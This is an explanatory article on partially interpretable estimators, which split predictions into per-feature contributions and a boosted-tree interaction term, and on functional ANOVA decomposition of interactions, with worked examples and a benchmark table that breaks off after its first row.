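# Partially Interpretable Estimators: Splitting a Prediction into Feature Contributions and a Small Interaction Term

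## Additive models, feature interactions and the idea of a leftover term

A partially interpretable estimator is a predictive model that computes each prediction as the sum of one contribution per feature (an input variable, such as age or income) and one further term for effects that depend on several features at once. A person can read the feature contributions, but the further term comes from a model too complex to read. The contributions therefore explain more of the prediction when the further term is small. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, and their journal version, *PIE* (2025), appeared in the INFORMS Journal on Computing. They built the model for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature.

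### Additive models

Every predictive model contains a prediction function f, a rule that turns the features of a case, x = (x₁, …, x_D), into a prediction f(x). *midr* (2025), a paper on software for interpreting models, calls a model a black box when people find it difficult to understand how x and f(x) correspond. An additive model avoids that difficulty by restricting the form of f:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

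Here β₀ is a constant and each f_j is a shape function, which depends only on feature j. A shape function can curve, jump or level off; linear regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line. Since each feature enters only one term, a plot of f_j shows the full effect of feature j on the prediction, and f_j(x_j) is that feature's contribution in a particular case.

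The restriction also has a statistical reason, which Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) gave in *Generalized Additive Models*. Estimating a free-form surface involves averaging the outcomes of cases that lie close together, and with many features hardly any cases do, although there are plenty of neighbours along a single feature. Their fitting procedure, backfitting, therefore takes one feature at a time. It subtracts from the outcome what the other shape functions currently predict, smooths the remainder against the feature, moves on to the next, and cycles until the fit stops improving.

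A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a plain sum of contributions could reach 1.4. A generalized additive model therefore uses a link function g to relate the expected outcome to the sum: g(E[y | x]) = f(x). For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is the logistic link, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. The sum can then take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1, but contributions add up in log-odds rather than percentage points. A contribution of +1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% if the other terms sum to zero, but only from 95% to 98% if they sum to 3. Additivity always refers to a particular scale, which in these models is the scale of the sum, so a model can be additive in log-odds even though a feature's effect on the probability depends on all the other features.

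The usual measure of how well a model fits numerical outcomes is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true outcome of case i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average for everyone gives 0. For yes-or-no outcomes Hastie and Tibshirani used a close analogue in their example of 306 breast cancer patients, where the task was to predict survival for five years from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. With three straight lines the model explained 7% of the deviance (the counterpart of variation), and with three smooth shape functions 13%. An earlier formula by other statisticians, which included the product of age and year, reached 15%. Letting the lines bend brought most of that gain, though survival remained hard to predict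 from these features in any form.

### Interactions

The product of age and year is an interaction, meaning a part of the function that no sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. *Feature Interaction*, a textbook chapter, explains the idea with two models that price a house from its size and location.

| Location | Size | First model | Second model | Closest sum to the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
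| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 | 375,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 | 225,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 | 275,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 | 125,000 |

The first model starts from a base of 150,000 and adds 100,000 for a big house and 50,000 for a good location. The second model predicts 100,000 more than this sum for a big house in a good location. No other choice of numbers can write the second model as a sum, because a big house would have to add the same amount in both locations, and here it adds 200,000 in the good location and 100,000 in the bad one.

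The last column shows the least-squares additive fit, assuming the four kinds of house are equally common. It misses every price by 25,000, and its R² against the second model is 0.93. Despite this high R², it estimates that extra size adds 150,000 to the price everywhere, which is wrong in both locations.

In the general definition from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), a function has an interaction between features j and k if the effect of changing x_j depends on the value of x_k. For numerical features, this means the mixed second derivative ∂²f / ∂x_j ∂x_k is nonzero for at least some inputs. In an additive model it is always zero, because differentiating by x_j leaves only the derivative of f_j(x_j), which doesn't depend on x_k. Interactions among three or more features are defined the same way, with higher derivatives.

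Boosted trees are the standard way to capture interactions in tabular data without naming them in advance. A regression tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features ("is the house big?", then "is the location good?") that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones and adding a scaled-down version of it to the total. The depth of the trees limits how many features can interact. If every tree contains only one question, each tree is a function of one feature and the whole ensemble is an additive model. Two questions in a row about different features can produce a pairwise interaction, and three can produce a three-way interaction. The ensemble often predicts very well, but several hundred overlapping trees are too many for a person to read, so practitioners treat it as a black box.

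### Three ways to treat interactions

A modeller who wants readable predictions can leave out interactions altogether. This doesn't reduce accuracy if the true relationship has no interactions, but otherwise it can. Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features, eight of which mattered, and included one interaction among three features and another between two. On a scale where guessing the median for every case gives an error of 1, the error was 0.69 with straight lines, 0.61 with single-feature curves and 0.49 when the model could use interactions.

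A GA2M is an additive model that also includes a limited number of pair terms. Each is a function of two named features, such as size and location, and a reader can still inspect it as a coloured map. Choosing the pairs is difficult because, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, the number of candidates quickly becomes hard to search, with 300 pairs for 25 features and 39,060 for 280. A GA2M also leaves out interactions of three or more features.

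PIE instead uses a single flexible term, in practice a set of boosted trees, to capture interactions of every kind. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a person whose income the model predicts to be $150,000. A PhD contributes $40,000, a computer science major $80,000 and a job in California $20,000. The black-box term adds the last $10,000 for combinations of features "that cannot be disentangled to individual features". The reader learns how large this leftover is but not which interactions produced it. The design rests on the hypothesis that single features account for the main trend in the data and interactions only for the "nuances". The second house model is a small counterexample, since its interaction is as large as the effect of size.

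Wang and colleagues compare this list with one in the style of SHAP, a method that attributes a finished model's prediction to its features. The SHAP-style list starts from an average income of $60,000 and adds $40,000 for the PhD, $20,000 for computer science and $20,000 for California, giving a prediction of $140,000. The two entries for computer science differ by $60,000, which is the average income that only the SHAP-style list shows separately. A contribution is measured relative to a baseline, and predictions alone do not determine that baseline. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding any constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Hastie and Tibshirani removed that freedom by requiring each shape function to average zero over the data, so that contributions measure departures from the average case.

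PIE splits each prediction into a readable part and an unreadable part. An earlier design from the same line of research, Wang and Lin's *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), splits the cases instead. Simple rules or a linear model predict the cases they can handle well, and a black box predicts the rest. People in the first group get a complete explanation of their predictions and people in the second get none, whereas PIE gives everyone a partial one.

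### Origins

Both parts of PIE's design are older than PIE. Hastie and Tibshirani turned additive models into a general tool for regression in 1986. In the same year, Engle, Granger, Rice and Weiss introduced partially linear regression in *Semiparametric Estimates of the Relation Between Weather and Electricity Sales*, which let temperature affect sales along an unknown curve. The form is y = β′X + θ(Z) + error, with ordinary coefficients β for some variables and an unknown function θ for others. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, showed how to estimate β so that its error shrinks with sample size about as fast as in a fully specified model. The method predicts both y and X from Z with a flexible model, then regresses what remains of y on what remains of X. Economists wanted the coefficients and mostly treated θ as a nuisance. Sani, Nabi and colleagues (2020),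 in *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, instead used the unknown function as an "uninterpretable residual" to improve a readable model's predictions. They predicted how many hours 5,665 heart surgery patients would spend in intensive care, using nine features from a risk score familiar to clinicians in the linear part and ten others in the residual. The typical error on 849 held-out patients was 53.7 hours, against 55.9 for linear regression and 54.6 for a random forest, a black-box average of many decision trees. These gains are modest and come from one split of the data. Eight of the nine readable coefficients hardly differed from those of plain linear regression, but the one for hypertension changed from −1.9 hours to +1.8. Because the two parts use different features, the residual contains the individual effects of the ten extra features as well as interactions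 among them, and neither part can represent an interaction between a readable feature and an extra one. PIE gives the same features to both parts, so it can include every interaction, but either part can also fit the same effect.

### Readable models, explanations and faithfulness

A model that is readable by construction computes its prediction directly from a list of feature contributions. For a black box, a method such as SHAP can produce the list after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes this way can do serious harm in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, and that modellers there should build readable models from the start. Wang and Lin support this on technical grounds, noting that an explainer only approximates the model's decision process, and that two explainers, or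 one explainer with different settings, can produce different accounts of the same prediction. But they add that readable models more often than not perform worse than black boxes on complicated tasks. Partly readable models are meant to close this gap.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. It separates faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss what produced the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks a measure of faithfulness into the altered inputs used to test the model, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way the results are combined into a score. Criteria that differ in these respects can rank the same explanations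 differently. For a model that adds up terms, it is enough to call an explanation faithful if it reports what the model actually computed for the prediction.

By that standard, the lines of a PIE prediction are faithful because they are the numbers the model adds, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give for claiming faithfulness. Other standards are harder to meet. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists the absence of false negatives as one formal version of faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must pick up every feature that matters. A PIE list can fail this test because training may drop a feature from the additive part, making its contribution zero for everyone, while the black-box term still takes that feature as an input and can change the prediction with it.

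The central questions about these models are how much of a prediction the leftover term must account for, which is empirical, and what we can still learn from the feature contributions when that share is large, which is a matter of interpretation. In a purely additive model, changing one feature changes the prediction by exactly the change in that feature's contribution. This no longer holds with a leftover term. The predicted price of the big house in the good location is made up of a base of 150,000, plus 50,000 for location, 100,000 for size and 100,000 for the interaction. A buyer who takes the size contribution as the price of the extra space underestimates it by half, because shrinking the house also removes the interaction, so the prediction falls by 200,000. The income example seems safer, with only $10,000 in the leftover term. If the leftover had been $100,000 of the $150,000, the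 other contributions would have been just as exact, but two-thirds of the predicted income would have been unexplained.

Even the size of the leftover depends on the rule used to divide the function. If the baseline is the small house in the bad location, the second house model has a leftover of 100,000 on one house and zero on the other three. If the single-feature terms instead account for as much of the prediction as possible, the leftover is plus or minus 25,000 on all four. Functional ANOVA is one such rule, which divides a function into a mean, single-feature effects and interactions for a given distribution of data.

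## Dividing a function into single-feature effects and pure interactions

The second house model allowed two different leftovers because a list of predictions doesn't determine where single-feature effects end and the interaction begins. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, demonstrate this freedom on functions of two features that are either 0 or 1. The function AND equals 1 when both features are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. All three of these formulas compute AND:

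- AND(x₁, x₂)
- x₁ + x₂ − OR(x₁, x₂)
- ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½XOR(x₁, x₂)

In the first formula, neither feature has any effect alone. In the second, each feature adds 1, and the interaction subtracts 1 if either or both are present. In the third, each feature adds ½, and the interaction subtracts ½ when the two differ. All three formulas give identical predictions, so no amount of data could show which reading is right.

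Suppose the four combinations are equally common and every term must average zero. The interaction in AND is then +0.25 when the features are equal and −0.25 when they differ. OR has the same interaction with the signs reversed. XOR has an interaction of ±0.5 and no single-feature effects. The three interactions therefore have the same checkerboard pattern and differ only in sign and size. Lengerich and colleagues describe AND and OR as XOR modified by main effects (another name for single-feature effects).

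This matters for research on interactions as well as for interpreting models. An earlier simulation study tested whether random forests can detect interactions between two genetic variants, and reached a pessimistic conclusion. Its "interaction only" data used coefficients of 0 for each variant and 1 for their product, while its "synergistic" data used 1 for all three. Lengerich and colleagues rewrote both formulas with centred terms and found an interaction of the same size, 0.25, in each. The main effects were 0.5 in the "interaction only" data and 1.5 in the "synergistic" data. The forests detected the interaction more easily when the main effects were stronger.

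Numerical features have the same problem. The usual textbook model of an interaction adds a product to a linear regression, and for any numbers α and β it can be rewritten as follows:

a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)x₁ + (c + dα)x₂ + d(x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

Measuring age from 50 instead of from birth is a shift of this kind. It changes the coefficient of the other feature without changing any prediction. For example, suppose a = 0, b = c = d = 1 and the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With α = β = 0, the product accounts for a third of the variance. With α = β = −1, both linear terms vanish and the product accounts for all of the variance. Centring each feature is enough only when the features are uncorrelated, because otherwise the product of the two centred features has a nonzero mean. Many pairs of α and β would remove that mean, and they give different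 main effects.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance") removes the freedom. It writes a function of D features as a constant, one term per feature, one per pair, one per triple and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + … + f_12…D(x)

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for statistically independent features. Its one condition is that every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed. In a pair table, every row and column must therefore average to zero.

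The case of two independent features shows why only one decomposition can satisfy the condition. Averaging f over both features removes every term except f₀, so f₀ must be the mean of f. Averaging over x₂ alone, with x₁ fixed, removes f₂ and f₁₂ and leaves f₀ + f₁(x₁). The main effect of x₁ is therefore the average prediction at that value of x₁, minus the overall mean. The interaction f₁₂ is what remains of f after subtracting f₀ and both main effects. The same argument extends to interactions among three or more features.

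For independent features, the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add to the variance of f. Dividing a term's variance by that total gives its Sobol index. The interaction share of a function is the sum of the Sobol indices of all terms that involve two or more features. It also equals 1 − R² for the best additive approximation of the function, since that approximation is the sum of the constant and the main effects. In the second house model, with the four kinds of house equally common, size accounts for 64% of the variance, location for 29% and the interaction for 7%, which matches the R² of 0.93.

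### Computing it by moving mass

Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm for models built from trees. A tree splits each feature at certain values, so its predictions are constant within the cells of a grid, and the whole ensemble reduces to tables, one for each group of features that occur together. For a pair table, the algorithm subtracts each row's weighted average from the row and adds it to the main effect of the feature that indexes the rows. It then does the same with the columns, and alternates between rows and columns until all the averages are zero. Finally, it moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. If the model has interactions among three or more features, the algorithm starts with the largest tables and works down. Every subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions never change. Lengerich and colleagues call the procedure mass-moving and its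 result a purified model.

Here is the procedure for the second house model, starting from the version whose baseline is the small house in the bad location. Values are in thousands.

| Term | Start | After averaging by location | After averaging by size | After centring main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 150 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| Good location | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Bad location | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
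| Big | 100 | 100 | 125 | 75 |
| Small | 0 | 0 | −25 | −75 |
| Good and big | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Good and small | 0 | −50 | −25 | −25 |
| Bad and big | 0 | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Bad and small | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

In the first step, the two houses in the good location have an average interaction of 50, which moves to the location effect. In the second step, the average interaction is 25 for the big houses and −25 for the small ones. The big house in the good location costs 400 in every column.

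One sweep was enough because the four kinds of house have equal weight. Lengerich and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the weights are equal along the rows or the columns. For other weights, they state a bound under which each sweep at least halves the mass still to be moved, and in their simulations with random weights, the first sweep moved nearly all of it. Strong correlation can make the procedure slower than the bound. For AND on two features that are each 1 half the time and have correlation r, every sweep after the first leaves a fraction r of the remaining mass, so at r = 0.9 a sweep removes only a tenth of it. The algorithm still reaches the same answer, but needs more sweeps.

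### The same function on different data

The averages in the zero-mean condition run over a distribution of cases, so the decomposition belongs to a function together with a population. AND shows how much the population matters. Let the two features be independent, and let each equal 1 with probability p. Then AND is the product x₁x₂, and

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

The first term is the mean, the next two are the main effects and the last is the interaction. Each main effect has variance p³(1 − p), and the interaction has variance p²(1 − p)². The total variance is p²(1 − p²), so the interaction's share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). Similar calculations give shares of p/(2 − p) for OR and 2p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p(1 − p)) for XOR.

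| Probability that a feature is 1 | Interaction share of AND | of OR | of XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Suppose two drugs are harmful only in combination. If one patient in ten takes each drug, a patient who takes the first is rarely harmed, because they usually don't take the second. Most of the variation in harm then comes from the interaction. If nine in ten take each drug, a patient who takes the first very likely takes the second too, so the first drug looks harmful by itself. A sum of two single-feature effects then accounts for 95% of the variance, even though the drugs act the same way in both populations.

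So a small leftover doesn't show that a function is nearly additive in general. The same model could have an interaction share of 5% on one hospital's patients and 82% on another's.

### What purification changed in fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model with pair terms: boosted trees of depth two, which do not prioritize main effects, and a GA2M that fits main effects first and then fits pair terms to what remains. Since nobody knows the true distribution of the features, they compared three sets of weights: equal weight for every cell, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two.

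COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and courts have used it in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released scores and outcomes for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Lengerich and colleagues trained models on these data, both to predict reoffending and to imitate the score. Before purification, many main effects in the boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in the other models. After purification, the boosted trees agreed with the other models much better. Someone auditing the score with the unpurified trees could have concluded that a characteristic lowers the predicted risk when it actually raises that risk. The choice of weights also considerably changed the size of the effects.

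For California Housing, a dataset of house prices by district from the 1990 census, the pair table of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This happened because the table still contained part of the separate effects of latitude and longitude, which apply to whole rows and columns, including cells where nobody lives. Purification removed the ocean peak and separated the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

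Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, measures a similar case in a boosted-tree model of the same data. The latitude–longitude interaction accounted for 16% of the variance under TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, but only 4% after purification. The purified main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which is hard to see in the TreeSHAP version.

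The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains lab tests and outcomes from intensive care, and the task was to predict death in hospital. The GA2M's age curve hardly changed, whichever weights the researchers used. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function that takes part in many interactions, changed a lot, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the weights. So fitting main effects first had reduced the problem but not solved it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't alter the model, so the jaggedness must already have been in the pair tables, which suggests the trees had fitted noise there.

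The true effects are not known for any of these datasets, and the evidence is mostly plots. The best support for the purified versions is that different kinds of model agree more closely after purification than before. The dependence on weights is harder to resolve. Equal weights include combinations that never occur, while training frequencies are unreliable for rare combinations. Lengerich and colleagues say that the weights should come from the true distribution and that estimating it remains an open problem.

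### Changing the scale of the output

The product x₁x₂ is the standard example of an interaction, yet log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂ has none. Lengerich and colleagues present this as a puzzle because taking a logarithm preserves the order of the predictions. With both features uniform between 0 and 1, functional ANOVA gives the product two linear main effects and a checkerboard-like interaction that accounts for one seventh of the variance. The logarithm has only two logarithmic main effects. In mixtures of the two, (1 − λ)log(x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂, the interaction has the same pattern and grows with λ.

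Additivity depends on the scale, as it does with log-odds and probabilities, and this resolves the puzzle. Doubling the price adds more dollars to an expensive house than to a cheap one, but it adds the same amount to the logarithm of either price. In the second house model, switching to log prices reduces the interaction share from 7% to under 2%. The first house model, which is exactly additive in dollars, has an interaction share of about 1% on the log scale. Neither scale is the true one. A buyer with a fixed budget probably cares about dollars, while someone comparing markets in different cities may care about percentages.

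Rescaling the output with an increasing function may remove an interaction that only strengthens or weakens a feature's effect, but it cannot remove one that reverses the effect. In XOR, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output when x₂ is 0 and lowers it when x₂ is 1. An increasing transformation preserves both directions. In an additive function, the same change in x₁ always has the same direction of effect, so no increasing transformation can make XOR additive.

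### Features that depend on one another

Hoeffding's formula defines a feature's main effect as the average prediction at a given value of that feature. The formula fails when features are correlated. For example, if a function returns x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁, the average prediction varies with x₂, so the formula assigns an effect to x₂ even though the function does not depend on it.

In 2007 Giles Hooker, building on earlier work by Charles Stone, generalised the decomposition to cover this case. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state it as an optimisation problem. They choose all terms together to minimise the squared difference between their sum and f, and require each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own features, a condition known as hierarchical orthogonality. No function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone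 can therefore predict any part of the pair term f₁₂, but the main effects f₁ and f₂ may be correlated with each other. Mass-moving produces this decomposition if its weights are the joint frequencies of the features.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit solution for features with a finite number of categories. For two features that are 0 or 1, the size of the interaction in each cell is proportional to 1 divided by the cell's probability. The interaction has one sign where the features agree and the opposite sign where they differ. If each feature is 1 half the time and the two agree in 80% of cases (a correlation of 0.6), AND has a mean of 0.4, main effects of ±0.25, and an interaction of +0.1 where the features agree and −0.4 where they differ. The interaction's share of the variance is then 1/6,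 half of what it was for independent features. For a general correlation r, the share is (1 − r)/(3 − r).

Products of numerical features behave similarly. Bénard decomposes x₃x₄ for two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each feature gets a U-shaped main effect, ρ(x² − 1)/(1 + ρ²), although x₃x₄ contains no single-feature term. When x₃ is large, x₄ tends to be large too, so the product grows roughly like x₃². The interaction share is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))², which equals 1 for uncorrelated features and 0.36 at a correlation of 0.5.

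Correlation also makes it harder to divide up the variance. In the AND example the total variance is 0.24. The two main effects have variances of 0.0625 each, the interaction has 0.04, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the correlation between the main effects and belongs to neither feature alone. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, call the variance of a term its structural contribution, and its covariance with other terms its correlative contribution. They also propose a separate measure of pure interaction, based on the Sobol indices the function would have if the features were independent but kept their individual distributions. For AND, the interaction's share of the variance is a third by this measure, which removes the effect of the correlation, and a sixth on the actual data, which reflects how the predictions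 vary among the cases that occur. With three or more dependent features, an interaction between x₁ and x₂ can be correlated with the main effect of x₃, and then the variance no longer splits into separate additive and interaction parts.

The decomposition is unique only if the dependence is not too extreme. Stone and Hooker assumed that the features fill a box and that their joint density stays between two positive constants. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) relaxes this to a requirement that, for every division of the features into two groups, the joint density is at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. Il Idrissi and colleagues weaken the requirements further. They require that no group of features is an exact function of features outside it, and that a matrix of the strongest possible partial correlations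 between groups is positive definite, which excludes degenerate forms of dependence. They also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that another choice would lead to a different decomposition.

The division is not unique when some combinations of feature values never occur. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, their whole effect can be assigned to either one, and Ferrere and colleagues note that both versions make identical predictions on every possible case. If two binary features are never both 1, three cells remain, and a constant and two main effects can fit any three numbers. XOR is a pure interaction when the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, but on these three cells it equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no interaction. Ferrere and colleagues therefore add simple terms first and include an interaction only if the terms already present cannot reproduce it. Large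 categorical tables nearly always have missing combinations. A well-known mushroom dataset contains 8,124 of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible combinations of its 22 features.

Until recently, the decomposition was hard to estimate from a sample for models with dependent features. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, handles each tree separately. It takes the grid formed by the tree's split points, assigns an unknown value to each cell of every main effect and pair table, and solves for these values by least squares, penalising both errors in reproducing the tree and slices with a nonzero average. On nine public datasets, main effects and pair terms reproduced boosted-tree models with an error of 0.1% to 3% of the variance. Interactions among three or more features were therefore a minor part of these models, even though the trees could include them.

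Ferrere and colleagues got a less clear result with a method that needs only a model's predictions. On six datasets, main effects and pair terms reproduced at least 80% of the variance of every fitted model. Higher-order interactions don't account for all of the missing variance. On California Housing, the method recovered 86% of the variance of a boosted-tree model and only 89% of the variance of an Explainable Boosting Machine, even though the latter is a GA2M, which has only main effects and pair terms. Most of the shortfall on that dataset probably comes from the polynomials the method uses to approximate each term.

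The share of a model's variance that main effects alone reproduce varies much more. In the categorical study, they reproduced essentially all the variance of a model for the mushroom data, where odour is decisive, and 45% for a model of Connect-4 positions. For a model that classifies poker hands, they reproduced 0.3%. You can infer almost nothing about a hand from a single card, so in an additive model with one black-box term, nearly every prediction would depend on the black box.

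Functional ANOVA's single-feature effects match the best additive fit when features are independent, but the two can differ when features are dependent. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and each 1 half the time, and that a third feature x₃ records whether both are 1, with a 5% error rate. For the function AND(x₁, x₂), functional ANOVA gives x₃ no effect, because the function doesn't use it, and the interaction accounts for 33% of the variance. A least-squares additive model can use x₃ as a stand-in for the interaction, which leaves only 16% of the variance unexplained. Training an additive part for accuracy can therefore shrink the unexplained part by crediting a feature that the function never used.

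## Partially interpretable estimators: an additive model plus one black-box term

Unlike functional ANOVA, which divides an existing function, PIE learns its single-feature curves and its trees together from the outcomes, so how much each part contributes to a prediction depends on the training procedure. Wang and colleagues describe that procedure in their 2021 preprint, which is also the source of all the accuracy figures for PIE given here. In the July 2025 journal version, they keep the two-part design and add a motive from earlier research, which found that a model can be interpretable without exposing all its details. They aim to explain the main components of a prediction and withhold complicated calculations that users may not need.

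### The model

A PIE model has the form

f(x) = π₀ + π₁(x₁) + … + π_d(x_d) + κ(x)

Wang and colleagues call feature j's contribution, π_j(x_j), its pie value. They call κ(x) the crust value, short for "cross-feature uninterpretable cost". The additive part g(x) is the sum of the pie values, including the constant π₀. For yes-or-no outcomes, f(x) is the log-odds.

Each shape function is a spline, a smooth curve that the model assembles from K fixed building blocks:

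π_j(x_j) = α_j1 ψ_j1(x_j) + … + α_jK ψ_jK(x_j)

Training only has to find the coefficients α of the building-block functions ψ. The R package by Wang, Yang and colleagues, documented in *A Partially Interpretable Model with Black-Box Refinement* (2025), uses five of these functions per numerical feature by default. Their wine data, with 11 numerical features and one categorical feature, therefore becomes 55 spline columns plus one categorical column. The journal version calls the additive part "linear", which presumably refers to the coefficients, since the package from the same year still fits curves.

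The crust value κ(x) is the sum of T boosted regression trees, which take the original features as input, not the spline columns. The preprint defines κ(x) as a term that "cannot be written as a sum of contributions to individual features", but training does not enforce this, so κ can contain large single-feature effects as well as interactions.

### The training objective

Training minimises the average loss of the combined prediction plus two penalties:

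(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, g(xᵢ) + κ(xᵢ)) + λ₁ J₁(g) + λ₂ J₂(κ)

The loss L is squared error for numerical outcomes and logistic loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The curves and the trees enter the same loss, so each can make up for the other's errors.

J₁ is a group-lasso penalty, which adds up the lengths of the features' coefficient vectors:

J₁(g) = Σ_j √(α_j1² + … + α_jK²)

The group lasso sets either all five of a curve's coefficients to zero or none of them, so a feature either keeps its curve or is removed from the additive part. An ordinary lasso penalises each coefficient separately and might set only two of the five to zero, which would distort the curve without removing the feature.

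J₂ is the sum of 1 + w² over every leaf of every tree, where w is the number that the leaf adds to the prediction. A tree with leaf values 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 adds 4.1 to the penalty, of which 4 is the number of leaves. The package puts outcomes on a standard scale, where leaf values are usually well below 1, so the penalty mostly limits how many leaves the trees have.

If λ₂ is infinite, the penalty on any leaf outweighs its benefit, so κ is zero and PIE becomes a sparse additive model. If λ₁ is infinite, every curve is flat and the prediction comes entirely from the trees. Wang and colleagues varied both parameters between these extremes on data about Parkinson's disease. Prediction error depended mainly on λ₂ and rose as λ₂ increased, while the share explained by the curves depended mainly on λ₁ and rose as λ₁ decreased.

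In the package manual, however, Wang and colleagues describe lambda2 as having the opposite effect, with larger values increasing the trees' contribution. Anyone who raises lambda2 to shrink the black-box term should therefore check the result by comparing the additive and tree parts of each prediction, which the package returns separately.

### One training round

All curves and trees start at zero, and the algorithm then repeats the same round until it converges. It begins by holding the trees fixed and going through the features one at a time. For feature j, it computes the gradient ∇_j, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the coefficients α_j change. It takes a step of size s the opposite way, to z = α_j − s∇_j, and then shrinks the result:

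α_j ← z · max(0, 1 − sλ₁/‖z‖)

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z. If ‖z‖ is below sλ₁, all the coefficients become zero and the curve goes flat. This combination of a gradient step and a shrinking step is a proximal update, the standard method for penalties that have a sharp corner at zero. The algorithm keeps s small enough that the objective cannot rise. After one pass through the features, it updates the constant with a plain gradient step, because the penalty does not apply to the constant.

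Next the algorithm holds the curves fixed and adds one tree. For each case, it computes the negative gradient of the loss, which shows how the prediction should move. With squared error, this is proportional to the residual y − f(x). With a yes-or-no outcome, it is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, so a case with a predicted 70% and the outcome "yes" gets the value 0.3. The algorithm fits a regression tree to these values, multiplies the tree by a small constant ν, and adds it to κ. Later rounds update the curves but not the trees already in κ.

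In the second house model, for example, if we measure prices in thousands relative to their average of 250 and code size and location as +1 (big or good) or −1 (small or bad), the price is 75 × size + 50 × location + 25 × size × location. With λ₁ = 0 and full steps, a single pass through the features finds the coefficients 75 and 50. This leaves ±25 for the tree to fit, the same interaction that functional ANOVA finds.

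The software seems to balance the two parts differently from the preprint. In *Introduction to PIE*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fit the wine data with 5 iterations and 200 boosting rounds, which suggests that the package adds many trees between updates of the curves, while the preprint's method adds one.

Wang and colleagues say that the earlier model by Sani and colleagues fits the readable part first and then adds the black box, whereas PIE's training alternates between the two. The two projects also had different statistical aims. Sani and colleagues derived doubly robust estimators, whose readable coefficients are correct in large samples if either of two auxiliary models is correct. PIE is trained to reduce prediction error, and its curves have no such guarantee.

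### Accuracy on eight datasets

Wang and colleagues compared PIE with five kinds of model on public data about wine quality, protein structure (CASP), ship propulsion (CBM), power-grid stability (gridp), household energy use (energyp), Parkinson's disease, crime rates and blog comments. One was XGBoost, a widely used implementation of boosted trees. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) sums a curve for each feature and terms for pairs of features. The GAM and the neural additive model (NAM) use only curves, which the NAM builds from small neural networks. The lasso is a linear regression that can drop features.

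They divided each dataset into five folds and tested on each fold after training on the other four. They measured relative prediction error (RPE), which equals 1 − R², so lower is better.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | XGBoost | PIE | EBM | GAM | NAM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 13 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.543 | 0.675 | 0.974 | 0.710 |
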